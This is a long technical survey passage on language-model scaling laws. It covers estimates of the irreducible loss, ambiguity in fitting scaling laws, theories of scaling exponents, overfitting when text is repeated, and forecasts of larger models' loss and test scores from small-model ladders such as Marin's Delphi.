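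The Farseer fit also gives absurd results for very large models trained on little data. As N grows, G(N) shrinks almost to zero, so the loss approaches the same tiny number even if the amount of data stays fixed. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on only 2 billion tokens of code, the formula gives a loss of about 0.08. The best loss that Luo and colleagues measured was 0.254, from a model trained on 341 billion tokens. Nobody would expect a huge model to reach a third of that loss on unfamiliar code after seeing less than a hundredth of the data. The formula is useful near the measured runs, but its limit is not a reliable estimate of the entropy of code.

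Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that the entropy a model has to learn should approach zero as the context gets longer. There are far more possible sequences of 4,095 tokens than any dataset can contain, so almost every such sequence in a dataset occurs only once and is followed by only one token. Within the dataset, the context therefore fully determines the 4,096th token, which has zero entropy. With longer contexts, this becomes true of nearly all the data.

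Luo and colleagues' argument is correct about the dataset as a fixed list of tokens, but the loss in a scaling law is the loss on new text. For example, in a record of a million flips of a fair coin, almost certainly no sequence of 60 flips occurs twice, so within the record each such sequence determines the flip after it. By their reasoning, the coin's entropy would be zero. But the next new flip is still equally likely to be heads or tails, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the record doesn't help predict it.

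Their own experiment measured loss on new text, 6.3 million tokens of private, professionally written code that they had checked for duplicates against the training data. A long sequence from this test set almost never occurs in the training data, so a memorised list of what followed each sequence would give no prediction for it. The model has to generalise, and the ordinary uncertainty about the next token returns. Majumdar's point about variable names and formatting applies to code too, so the token the programmer typed next remains uncertain even when it is clear exactly what the program should do.

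This objection doesn't apply to Hilberg's version of a zero floor, because his claim is about the language itself, not a finite sample of it. But the claim only concerns the limit of unlimited context. For a context of 4,096 tokens, both Hilberg's hypothesis and the ordinary definition of entropy give a floor above zero, but how far above is an open question.

### What the uncertainty costs

Suppose a model has a loss of 1.90 nats per token. Its reducible loss is 0.21 if the floor is 1.69, but only 0.08 if the floor is 1.82. Halving the reducible loss would bring the model to about 1.80 in the first case, but no model could reach 1.80 in the second. A statement such as "this model has removed 90% of the reducible loss" can therefore be far off even if every measured loss is exact.

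The floor of 1.69 came from a faulty fit, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. But the corrected floor of 1.82 has a standard error of about 0.03, which puts the reducible loss between 0.02 and 0.14 if the floor is within two standard errors of the estimate. The estimate of the floor for recent web pages is similarly uncertain. The loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is 0.016 nats per byte above the central estimate and 0.074 above the low end of the range, so 5% of its loss might still be removable if the central estimate is right, and 22% if the low end is.

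An error in the estimated floor also changes the estimated exponent. The Delphi models in Ravanbakhsh's tests had losses between 0.665 nats per byte, at 447 million parameters, and 0.446, at 9.7 billion. A power law through these two points has an exponent of 0.25 if the floor is 0.260, and 0.35 if it is 0.334. The two curves are never more than 0.008 apart between these sizes, so it is hard to tell a low floor with a small exponent from a high floor with a large one using data from this range. For a model with 100 times as many parameters as the largest, the curves predict losses of 0.318 and 0.356.

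The usual way to fit a scaling law is to start an optimiser from many different guesses, improve each guess until the optimiser gets stuck, and keep the best result. This doesn't show how close the result is to the best possible fit, or whether very different parameters would fit just as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied this problem systematically in *Ambiguous Fits*.

Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the Chinchilla law separately to four sets of training runs from earlier studies, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and the Delphi models. They used the usual method, with 3,125 starting guesses for each set. They then searched for other parameters that fitted the same data at least as well, and compared the fits' predictions at 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the set of runs, the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between fits by a factor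 of 14 to 146. The search could have missed more extreme fits, so the true factors may be larger.

Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation. To measure how much, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a method that is guaranteed to come within a chosen distance of the best possible fit. They rewrote the law so that raising any parameter can only raise the predicted losses. The lowest and highest corners of a box of parameter values therefore give the lowest and highest predictions for each run. If a measured loss lies outside that interval, every fit in the box must miss it by at least its distance from the interval. The method discards boxes whose unavoidable error exceeds the error of the best fit found so far, and splits the others into smaller boxes. They found that the usual procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum, depending on the set of runs.

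Even nearly optimal fits can disagree widely when extrapolated. On a synthetic set of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible fitting error. At 300 times the largest scale in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of about 75. The parameters that fit almost equally well form a long, curved region, in which changes in the coefficient and the exponent can offset a change in the floor. The guaranteed method is still too slow to map this region at such small tolerances for the full law, which includes both size and data, so nobody has established how much of the 14- to 146-fold spread would remain if the optimisation were perfect.

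These factors are large even though the differences in loss behind them are small. The curve is almost flat near the floor, so a small change in the target loss or in E greatly changes the compute needed. Estimates of the compute needed to reach a particular loss are the most sensitive to E.

Comparisons between two kinds of model can depend on the floor too. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared two designs for models that take both images and text. One has a separate, pretrained network for processing images, called a visual encoder. The other feeds patches of the image directly to the language model. For each design, they fitted

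L(C) = E + K/C^γ

where C is the training compute. On tasks with images, the design without an encoder was worse at every budget they tested. At the largest, it needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss. But its loss was falling faster, and the fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ operations. When the researchers resampled their data, the middle 80% of the estimates lay between 4.2 × 10²¹ and 1.0 × 10²². They also tested what happens if developers train each model on five times as many tokens as would be optimal for its size, which moved the crossing to about 1.2 × 10²².

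The forecast assumes that the irreducible loss, E, depends only on the data. If both designs have the same E, the one with the larger exponent must eventually reach a lower loss. The entropy of the text and images is the same for both designs, but a design that could never quite match the true probabilities would level off above it. If the design without an encoder levelled off even slightly higher than the other, the crossing would come later or not at all, and the resampling interval does not cover that possibility.

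## Why do larger models predict unseen text better?

Larger language models predict held-out text better, even though modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Scaling laws describe how loss falls with size but do not explain why. Classical statistics gives reasons to expect larger models to do worse, because a model with more parameters can fit more of the accidental details in its training data, such as typing errors, that do not recur in new text. For example, a twenty-term polynomial can pass through any twenty points and still predict badly between them.

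The loss on held-out text has three parts: the irreducible loss, the amount by which the training loss exceeds it, and the generalisation gap between held-out and training loss. Extra parameters help a model fit its training text, which lowers the training loss, but the classical worry is that they widen the generalisation gap by a larger amount.

### Why the gap stays small

In ordinary pretraining, a model sees each text about once, so memorising a passage does little to lower the loss on later passages, whereas learning a rule of grammar or a widely mentioned fact helps with many of them. The loss can still be lower on the training text than on held-out text, which the model hasn't seen, but each training passage has been used to update the parameters only once. Developers also usually train larger models on more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of text grows in proportion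 to the number of parameters.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, turned this into a mathematical bound. They keep each context in the training text fixed and imagine drawing the next token afresh from its true distribution. The bound limits how much worse the model would do on the fresh tokens than on the actual ones. It says nothing directly about entirely new documents. The argument has three steps:

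- For a model chosen before anyone saw the data, luck can make the average loss on the actual tokens only slightly lower than on fresh ones. The less the loss varies from token to token, the smaller the effect of luck.
- Training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every possible model at once. The price depends on how many bits it takes to write the model down. Rounding each parameter to b bits gives a description length of S ≈ 0.69 × b × N/D nats per training token.
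- A single token to which the model gave almost no probability could make the loss enormous. Mixing in a small amount of random guessing puts a limit on the worst case.

For the rounded and mixed model, the result is

fresh-token loss ≤ training loss + S log V + v√S + √(2S) + rounding loss

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and v measures how much the loss varies. Finzi and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of 50,000, three bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, so S is about 1/9. The four added terms are about 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10, or 1.8 nats in total. With a training loss of about 2, the guaranteed loss is below 4, while random guessing would give about 11. The bound therefore rules out pure memorisation, but it is much too loose to predict the actual gap, which is tiny.

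They evaluated the bound on Pythia models at the point in training where each had processed about 20 tokens per parameter. The bound improved with size, as did the training loss. By their fit, v fell from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 7 billion. But the two largest terms in the bound depend only on S and the vocabulary, and they stay constant if the ratio of tokens to parameters and the number of bits stay constant.

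There is also reason to think that S itself shrinks. While a model trains, it predicts each new token somewhat worse than the finished model would. The sum of these differences over the run is an estimate of the most information the model can have absorbed from the text. If the loss during training follows the Chinchilla law, this sum grows more slowly than the number of tokens. With the refitted coefficients, it comes to about 0.21 nats per token for a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, but 0.04 for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Larger models therefore store less per training token, even with the same number of parameters per token. For the Pythia models, this method gave a looser bound than counting bits, but Finzi and colleagues expect it to become tighter at about 20 to 30 billion parameters.

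The gap should shrink if the loss follows the observed power law, but this argument does not explain why the training loss follows that law, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. Since the gap is so small when text is not repeated, nearly all of a larger model's advantage must come from fitting its training text better.

### Theories of the exponent

One theory treats prediction as drawing a map. A network turns each context into a long list of numbers, but the lists may all lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, d. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that a model with N parameters divides this surface into about N regions and uses a simple linear approximation in each. The width of a region is then proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the width, and the excess loss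 with the square of the error, so

reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters, which would explain why progress is slow for complicated data and continues over many orders of magnitude.

The formula worked well when small networks learned to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs, but less well for language. The exponent of 0.076 in Kaplan's law implies 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a GPT-type model. This doesn't refute their theory, because they treat 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, since a function with a simple structure is easier to learn. But Kaplan's law has no floor on the loss. The refitted Chinchilla law does, and its exponent of 0.35 would imply only 11 dimensions, which is much further from the measured value.

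*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to the amount of data. With more examples, a new point is closer to its nearest known neighbour, so the data exponent is also inversely proportional to d. In the paper's experiments with images, changing the dataset or adding noise changed the exponent considerably, but merging the classes into broader ones did not.

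*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats what a language model learns as a set of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. Suppose that the k-th most common skill is needed for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+α), and that each skill takes up c parameters. A model with N parameters then learns roughly the N/c most common skills. The skills it lacks are needed for a share of tokens proportional to N^−α, so the reducible loss is also proportional to N^−α.

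In a test on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of decreasing frequency, networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly at a particular network size. The average loss still fell smoothly as a power law, so a smooth scaling curve can consist of many abrupt improvements.

The evidence from real language is much weaker. The loss of the Pythia models fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083, so the theory predicts that the frequencies of skills fall with an exponent of about 1.08. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens into possible skills by which parameter changes would improve the prediction of each token. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This fits the prediction, but it also fits any size exponent from 0.04 to 0.44. The loss on most individual tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. This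 could mean that most tokens need several skills, or that skills are not discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory by deriving the power law in the frequency of subtasks instead of assuming it, and suggests that networks learn subtasks gradually and in parallel.

The skills theory also predicts a data exponent of α/(1+α), because rare skills need more text before enough examples turn up. For a size exponent of 0.35 this gives 0.26, well below the 0.37 in the refitted Chinchilla law.

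Unlike these two theories, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that the exponent mostly does not depend on the data. A model's width, m, is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token, typically a few thousand at most. The vocabulary alone has tens of thousands of tokens, so the model has to represent many features with overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. When there are many more directions than dimensions, spread out as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between two directions is about 1/m, and the loss from this interference is proportional to the squared overlap. In a small artificial model, the loss fell as roughly 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. When the researchers made the model represent only the most common features, without overlap,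 the exponent depended on the frequencies again, much as in the skills theory.

Across four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the size-dependent part of the loss fell with width m as m^−0.91, close to the predicted m^−1. In Hoffmann's models, the number of parameters grew as about m^2.5, so an exponent of 1 for width would correspond to 0.40 for the number of parameters, not far from the fitted 0.35. But wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the measurement cannot show that width alone is responsible.

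Liu and Gore later added the effect of depth, which gives the size exponent of one third. They also derived an exponent of one third for training time from the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As the predictions sharpen, the updates to the parameters get weaker in a way that hardly depends on the data. In a single pass over the text, more training time means more tokens, so the data exponent should be about one third too. With these exponents fixed in advance, their formula fitted both Hoffmann's runs and the Farseer runs well. This fit is only moderate evidence for the exponents, because a change in the fitted floor can compensate for a wrong exponent.

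Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, return to the view that the data sets the exponent. They study kernel regression, a simpler method than a neural network, in which the data varies a lot in some directions and very little in others. Suppose that the variance in the i-th direction is proportional to i^−q. (The paper prints i^(−1/q), but its derivation needs i^−q.) A strict fit misses real detail, and a loose fit picks up noise. At the best compromise, the excess error after n examples falls as n^−α, where

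α = 2s/(2s + 1/q)

and s measures how smooth the function to be learned is. The variance falls more slowly when the data is more redundant, in their terminology, and learning is then slower. A measured exponent alone cannot test the formula, since many pairs of s and q give the same value. The formula also concerns the number of examples, not the size of the model.

### An exponent predicted from the text itself

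A stronger test is to measure a property of the text, calculate the exponent from it and only then compare it with the loss curves. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did this for the amount of training data. Their theory needs two exponents, both of which describe how language changes with distance:

- γ describes how much context helps. As in Hilberg's hypothesis, the entropy of the next token falls towards its limit as n^−γ, where n is the number of tokens of context.
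- β describes how quickly the link between two tokens weakens. The strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−β. (This is not the β of the Chinchilla law or of Hilberg's hypothesis.)

A model can only learn to use a distant token if the training text contains enough evidence that the token matters. In a text of P tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about P^(−1/2). Real correlations at distance n stand out from this noise when n^−β is larger than P^(−1/2), so the longest usable distance is

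n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If the model makes good use of everything within this distance, its loss is about the entropy of the next token given n* tokens of context. That entropy exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to (n*)^−γ. Substituting for n* gives

L(P) − H∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

where H∞ is the entropy with unlimited context. For a β of 0.88 and a γ of 0.325, ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times as long, which lowers the excess loss to about 65% of its previous value.

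Cagnetta and colleagues measured the exponents on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They got β by counting how often each pair of tokens occurs at each distance. Counting cannot give γ, because most long contexts occur only once, so they trained models and measured how the loss fell as the context got longer. Several architectures gave similar values of γ, which suggests that it reflects the text rather than the models.

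| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on different amounts of each text. The predictions matched the results well. On WikiText, the interval for the measured exponent overlapped with the predicted range when they fitted all eight points of the learning curve. On TinyStories, the two overlapped when they fitted up to the first 10 of the 12 points. This agreement is more impressive than a good fit because the theory has no constants to adjust to the learning curves.

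The theory also makes a more detailed prediction about the loss at each context length. These losses start to improve at different amounts of data, but they should all follow one curve if the loss is multiplied by n^γ and the amount of data is divided by n^(2β). The measured curves largely coincided, and for the GPT-2-style models the agreement got visibly worse with values of β outside the measured range. The LLaMA-style model on TinyStories was an exception, as its curves coincided best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7. The researchers also tested the assumption that models quickly learn to use the context within reach. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the remaining error fell faster with data than the overall loss did, as the theory requires.

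The usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens. In WikiText the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent might change with more data. Nobody has tested the theory on trillions of tokens or on contexts of 100,000 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues also fitted the learning curves without subtracting a loss floor, so their exponents are more comparable to Kaplan's 0.095 for data than to the 0.37 in the refitted Chinchilla law. These exponents are not evidence against Liu and Gore's exponent of one third, which describes only the loss above the floor.

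The theory covers only models large enough that data is the limiting factor, so it explains why more text helps but not why more parameters do. Majumdar tries to explain both, using assumptions about how correlations within the output are spread over different patterns. In his formula, the reducible loss is the larger of a size term and a data term, so adding parameters does nothing while data is the bottleneck. The fits by Videau and colleagues suggest that the reducible loss is somewhere between the larger term and the sum of the two. In their formula, a k of 1 gives the sum, while a k of zero would leave only the larger term if the slope of each term were held fixed, and their fitted k was above zero but well below 1.

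Researchers have not settled whether the exponent depends on the text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found power-law scaling even for models trained on random walks on graphs, where the data has no obvious power law. This supports Liu and Gore's claim that power-law scaling does not require a power law in the data, but not their claim that the exponents are always the same.

### When the text runs out

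This assumes that a larger model gets enough new text. If it is trained on the same text many times, memorising passages does lower the training loss, and the classical worry about overfitting is justified. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a model trained for 100 passes over its data, whose held-out loss reached a minimum of 4.015 on the 16th pass and then rose for the rest of training.

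Stopping early avoids the rise, but does not make a larger model better. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens and tuned the learning rate and number of passes for each size. Making the model ten times larger improved the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for diffusion models, which generate text by gradually refining a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. When trained on the same text, larger models started to overfit after fewer passes, and more unique text delayed overfitting.

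The Chinchilla law cannot describe overfitting, because the loss it predicts always falls as model size N grows. Two laws from May 2026 add a penalty for overfitting. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the penalty grows with the number of times the text is repeated, and more than proportionally with the ratio of model size to unique text. With a single pass over the text, the penalty is zero and the law reduces to the Chinchilla law.

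Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a more general formula. They separate the number of unique tokens, D, from the total number of tokens seen, T, which counts repeats:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

The three terms in h stand for too few parameters, too little training and overfitting. L₀, about 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. When h is small, the loss is roughly E plus a multiple of h, as in the Chinchilla law with an extra term. When h is very large, the loss approaches L₀ instead of growing without limit. L is the lowest held-out loss at any point in training, so the formula assumes that developers stop training then.

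With unlimited training the middle term vanishes. As N grows, the first term falls and the overfitting term rises, so the loss is lowest at

N* = (αaD^δ / γc)^(1/(α+γ))

Increasing a model beyond this size makes it worse, however long it trains. With Bryant and Liu's illustrative values of α = 0.34, γ = 0.5 and δ = 1, ten times as much unique text makes the best size about 15 times larger. In their experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 parameters.

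They compared the formula with five others on nine sets of training runs, four of their own and five from published studies of language models. For each set, they predicted the results of the runs with the most compute and, separately, those with the most unique data. The new formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests. On published runs with repeated text, its errors were about 6% for the largest compute budgets and 5% for the most data, compared with 8% and 7% for the best alternative. But it did poorly on one of the two tests with their own language models, which they trained on TinyStories. Its error for the largest compute budgets was about 18%, compared with about 8% for an older repeated-data formula that has no overfitting term.

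For a fixed amount of text, Bryant and Liu's formula implies that the loss eventually returns to that of an untrained model as N grows, but this is an assumption rather than a finding. In the theory of Bahri and colleagues, the loss instead approaches a limit that depends on the data as networks get wider. In some experiments with other kinds of model, held-out error rises as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Bryant and Liu's formula has no second fall, and they did not see one in their experiments. However, they note that recording only the best loss of each run tends to hide double descent, and that the peak could lie between the sizes they tested.

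## How well do small models forecast a larger one?

No theory can yet predict the loss of a particular large model, so developers extrapolate from small ones. This works well for loss if they train the small models in the same way as the large one. Forecasts of test scores are much less reliable, partly because small models often score close to zero on the tests developers care about.

### The procedure

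A forecast usually takes five steps:

1. Fix a recipe, meaning a set of rules that gives the architecture, data and training settings for any compute budget.
2. Train a "ladder" of small models with that recipe at several budgets.
3. Fit a scaling law to the losses of most of these models, and check it against the rest.
4. Extrapolate the law to the budget of the large model and record the forecast.
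5. Train the large model and compare its loss with the forecast.

The fourth step matters because researchers who already know the result can try different formulas, or drop runs that don't fit, until the curve passes through it.

OpenAI made such forecasts widely known in 2023, when it reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It did not publish GPT-4's size or training data, so outsiders could not check the forecast.

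Forecasts become less certain the further they extrapolate. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses a law in which the reducible loss is proportional to 1/C^γ, where C is the training compute. If the fitted curve is right at the largest of the small runs but the exponent γ is off by 0.01, the forecast of the reducible loss at 300 times the compute is off by a factor of 300^0.01, or about 6%. An error in the estimated loss floor adds to this error or partly cancels it.

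### Delphi

The best-documented forecast comes from Marin, an open project for training language models. In 2026 it released Delphi, a family of models trained with the same recipe. The details are in Marin's published description of one of the smaller models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*.

The ratio of width to depth barely changes with model size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model has 33 layers and a width of 3,328, and the largest model has 51 layers and a width of 5,376, so both have a little over 100 units of width per layer. The optimiser, AdamH, keeps the overall magnitude of each weight matrix at its starting value. This removes the need for weight decay, a setting that normally controls the size of the weights and may need a different value at each scale.

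The learning rate depends on the size of the run. One factor in its formula is (2.5 billion/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens. This factor is 0.74 for a run of 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for one of 628 billion. The warm-up takes the first 10% of every run, which avoids the fixed-length warm-up that Porian and colleagues criticised in Kaplan's set-up. The learning rate decays to zero over the last 20%.

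Marin fitted its law to small runs and registered a forecast for a run with about 300 times as much compute. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) counts 81 small runs in the suite and seven larger ones of 10²¹ to 10²³ operations. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the largest model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens. Its final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

The refitted Chinchilla law gives a rough idea of how accurate the forecast was, although Delphi used different data. It predicts a loss of about 2.03 nats for a model of this size trained on this much text, and 0.22 nats of that is reducible. An error of 0.2% is then 0.004 nats, or about 2% of the reducible loss. By the same law, going from the small runs to the large one would lower the loss by about 0.4 nats, so the forecast was wrong by only about 1% of the improvement. If the exponent were the only source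 of error, Marin would have had to know it to within about 0.003 for a forecast this accurate.

Some of this accuracy could be luck, since there was only one run at the largest budget. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that laws that fitted the same small runs equally well extrapolated very differently, and Delphi was one of their examples. Further registered forecasts are therefore more informative than a closer analysis of the first.

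Marin has made at least two more forecasts. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of which are used for each token. Before training began, the team forecast a loss of 2.252. The final loss was lower, which is a better result for the model but still an error in the forecast.

The other forecast is for a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Marin predicted its loss curve by extrapolating from four smaller runs. Li and Liu compared that curve with 14 measurements from the first 15% of training and found an average error of 0.058 nats. They had made their own forecast on 25 August 2026 using TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables to predict a missing entry from the other rows. Their forecast had an average error of 0.022 nats.

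TabPFN had an advantage because Li and Liu also gave it five measurements from the first 4% of the large run. With only the four smaller runs, its error was 0.079, worse than that of Marin's law. Early measurements from the large run seem to help more here than a more sophisticated way to extrapolate. However, these errors are for the early part of training and may be a poor guide to how well the methods forecast the final loss.

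### Where forecasts go wrong

A ladder gives a misleading curve if the quality of the training settings changes with size. Li and Liu found that in StepLaw, a public collection of about 2,600 training runs, the best learning rate fell as models got larger and rose with the amount of training text. A learning rate tuned on a small model would therefore have been too high for a larger one trained on the same text. When they gave estimates of the best learning rate and batch size at each scale to TabPFN, its average error in predicting the final loss of larger models fell from 0.025 to 0.016 nats.

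*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), which studies AdamH and related optimisers, measures how much the best learning rate changes with model size. It tests a range of learning rates at each size to find the best one, then divides the highest of these best rates by the lowest. A ratio of 1 would mean that the best rate for the small models is also the best for the large ones.

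Mixing runs with different training data makes forecasts even worse. The DataDecide family combines 25 data mixtures with many model sizes. Li and Liu fitted a Chinchilla law to its models of up to 530 million parameters and used it to predict the losses of models with 750 million and 1 billion. The average error was 0.110 nats. TabPFN's error was about the same, 0.112, without the name of the data mixture, but fell to 0.018 with it. Nearly all of the error therefore came from ignoring the data mixture rather than from the small increase in size.

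A ladder with too few models may not determine the law. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a power law with a floor to four public model families, leaving out the largest model in each. This left four or five points to determine three constants. The fitted floor was zero in three of the four families, which can't be right. These models had also been trained further after pretraining, which made their losses less regular than Delphi's.

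The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the formula. *Predictable Scale (Part II)*, which introduced the Farseer law, reports that this law extrapolates better than the Chinchilla law, as Luo and colleagues also found for code. The Chinchilla law's errors in their experiments were roughly ten times as large as Delphi's, or larger.

### The trouble with parabolas

Developers also use small models to decide how large the big one should be. Many follow Hoffmann's second method and look for the best size at each of several compute budgets. For each budget, they fit a parabola to the losses against the logarithm of model size and take its lowest point as the best size. They then fit a power law relating best size to budget and use it to estimate the best size for the large run.

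*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that fitting a parabola can give the wrong answer even with perfect data. A parabola is symmetric, but under the Chinchilla law the true curve is steeper on one side unless α and β are equal. The parabola's lowest point is therefore slightly to one side of the true minimum.

They tested this on losses generated from the published Chinchilla law. The error was about 4% when the tested sizes ranged from a sixteenth of the best size to 16 times it, and 0.3% when they ranged from half to double. The error is the same at every budget, so the exponent is right and only the coefficient is wrong. But if the tested sizes are off-centre by an amount that changes with the budget, the exponent is wrong too.

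Czech and colleagues estimated what the parabola method's error could cost for Meta's Llama 3, using data they read from a published plot. At the full budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the parabola method gave a training token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the whole law. If the direct fit is right, following the parabolas would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). The waste is small compared with the error in the token count because the loss changes slowly near the best size.

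This calculation assumes that the direct fit is correct, which it may not be. But when the researchers removed the budgets with off-centre or nearly flat curves, the parabola method gave almost the same answer as the direct fit, which is fairly good evidence that the discrepancy came from the parabolas. The simulated errors were larger for models that combine text with audio or images, where α and β tend to differ more. For two such models, the waste was 8% and 10%.

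Direct fitting has a reputation for being unstable because it has to find five constants at once. Czech and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by searching only for α and β, trying a fine grid of values for both. Once α and β are fixed, the law is a weighted sum of 1, 1/N^α and 1/D^β, so least squares can find the weights E, A and B, constrained to be non-negative. This solves the problem of optimisers stopping too early, as Hoffmann's did, but doesn't help when many different laws fit the data about equally well.

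### From loss to test scores

Developers care about loss mainly as a guide to what a model can do. They can't reliably forecast a larger model's test score by fitting a curve directly to small models' scores if those scores are all near zero, because such scores are compatible with almost any later rise. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Delphi models trained with less than 10²² operations all score between 0.5% and 2%, while the largest Delphi model scores 25.9%.

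The usual solution is a forecast in two steps. The first uses a quantity that improves steadily even in small models, such as the loss on a correct worked solution, in bits per byte:

bits per byte = E + K/C^γ

The second step converts this into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁ × bits per byte

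The constant b₁ is negative, because accuracy rises as the loss falls.

Marin used this method to forecast Delphi's scores on GSM8K, the HumanEval programming problems and the MMLU exam questions. For multiple-choice questions, Marin replaced bits per byte with the log-probability of each answer choice. The small Delphi models score too close to chance to determine the sigmoid, so Marin fitted it to public models from other families, including Qwen 3, Llama and OLMo 2. A relation fitted across existing models is called an observational scaling law. It avoids the need to train a new ladder, but assumes that models from different developers have the same accuracy when they have the same loss.

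van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method again on Delphi and GSM8K. When they fitted both steps to the small Delphi models alone, the forecast was almost a flat line at zero, and the errors were 16 to 24 percentage points. Adding eleven public models gave a good sigmoid. But the forecasts were still poor when the small runs were far from the target, because the predicted bits per byte were slightly wrong.

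A small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as the loss falls from 0.55 to 0.45 bits per byte. Near the middle of the curve, an error of 0.01 bits per byte, or 2% of the loss, changes the predicted accuracy by about 11 percentage points. At either end of the curve, the same error would barely change the prediction. The largest Delphi model is close to the steep part of the curve for GSM8K, so its accuracy on that benchmark was hard to predict.

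The sigmoid also requires public models that are already better at the task than the one a developer plans to train, and there may be none for the most advanced developers.

The assumption that equal loss means equal accuracy is also doubtful. In the same study, van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models from different families by their loss on correct solutions and compared this with their ranking by accuracy. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random order. It was 0.33 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. This is a severe test because the models' accuracies were all within about a percentage point of each other, but on Humanity's Last Exam the ranking by loss was no better than a random order.

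*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Lourie, Hu and Cho, challenges such forecasts more generally. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite it for the finding that scaling laws fitted directly to accuracy are often unreliable.

### Are the jumps real?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for abilities that were absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

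Their argument is clearest when every token of an answer has to be right. If a model gets each of 20 tokens right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

The model improves steadily in the first column, but the score in the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. A score that gives credit for each correct token would show no jump.

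Delphi supports this account. Marin notes that below about 10²¹ operations, accuracy stays near chance while the probabilities behind it improve smoothly. The small models also have some of the ability already. When van Adrichem and colleagues showed them a worked solution with half of the words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations solved more than 7% of the GSM8K problems. Without this help, accuracy stayed near zero until 10²² operations.

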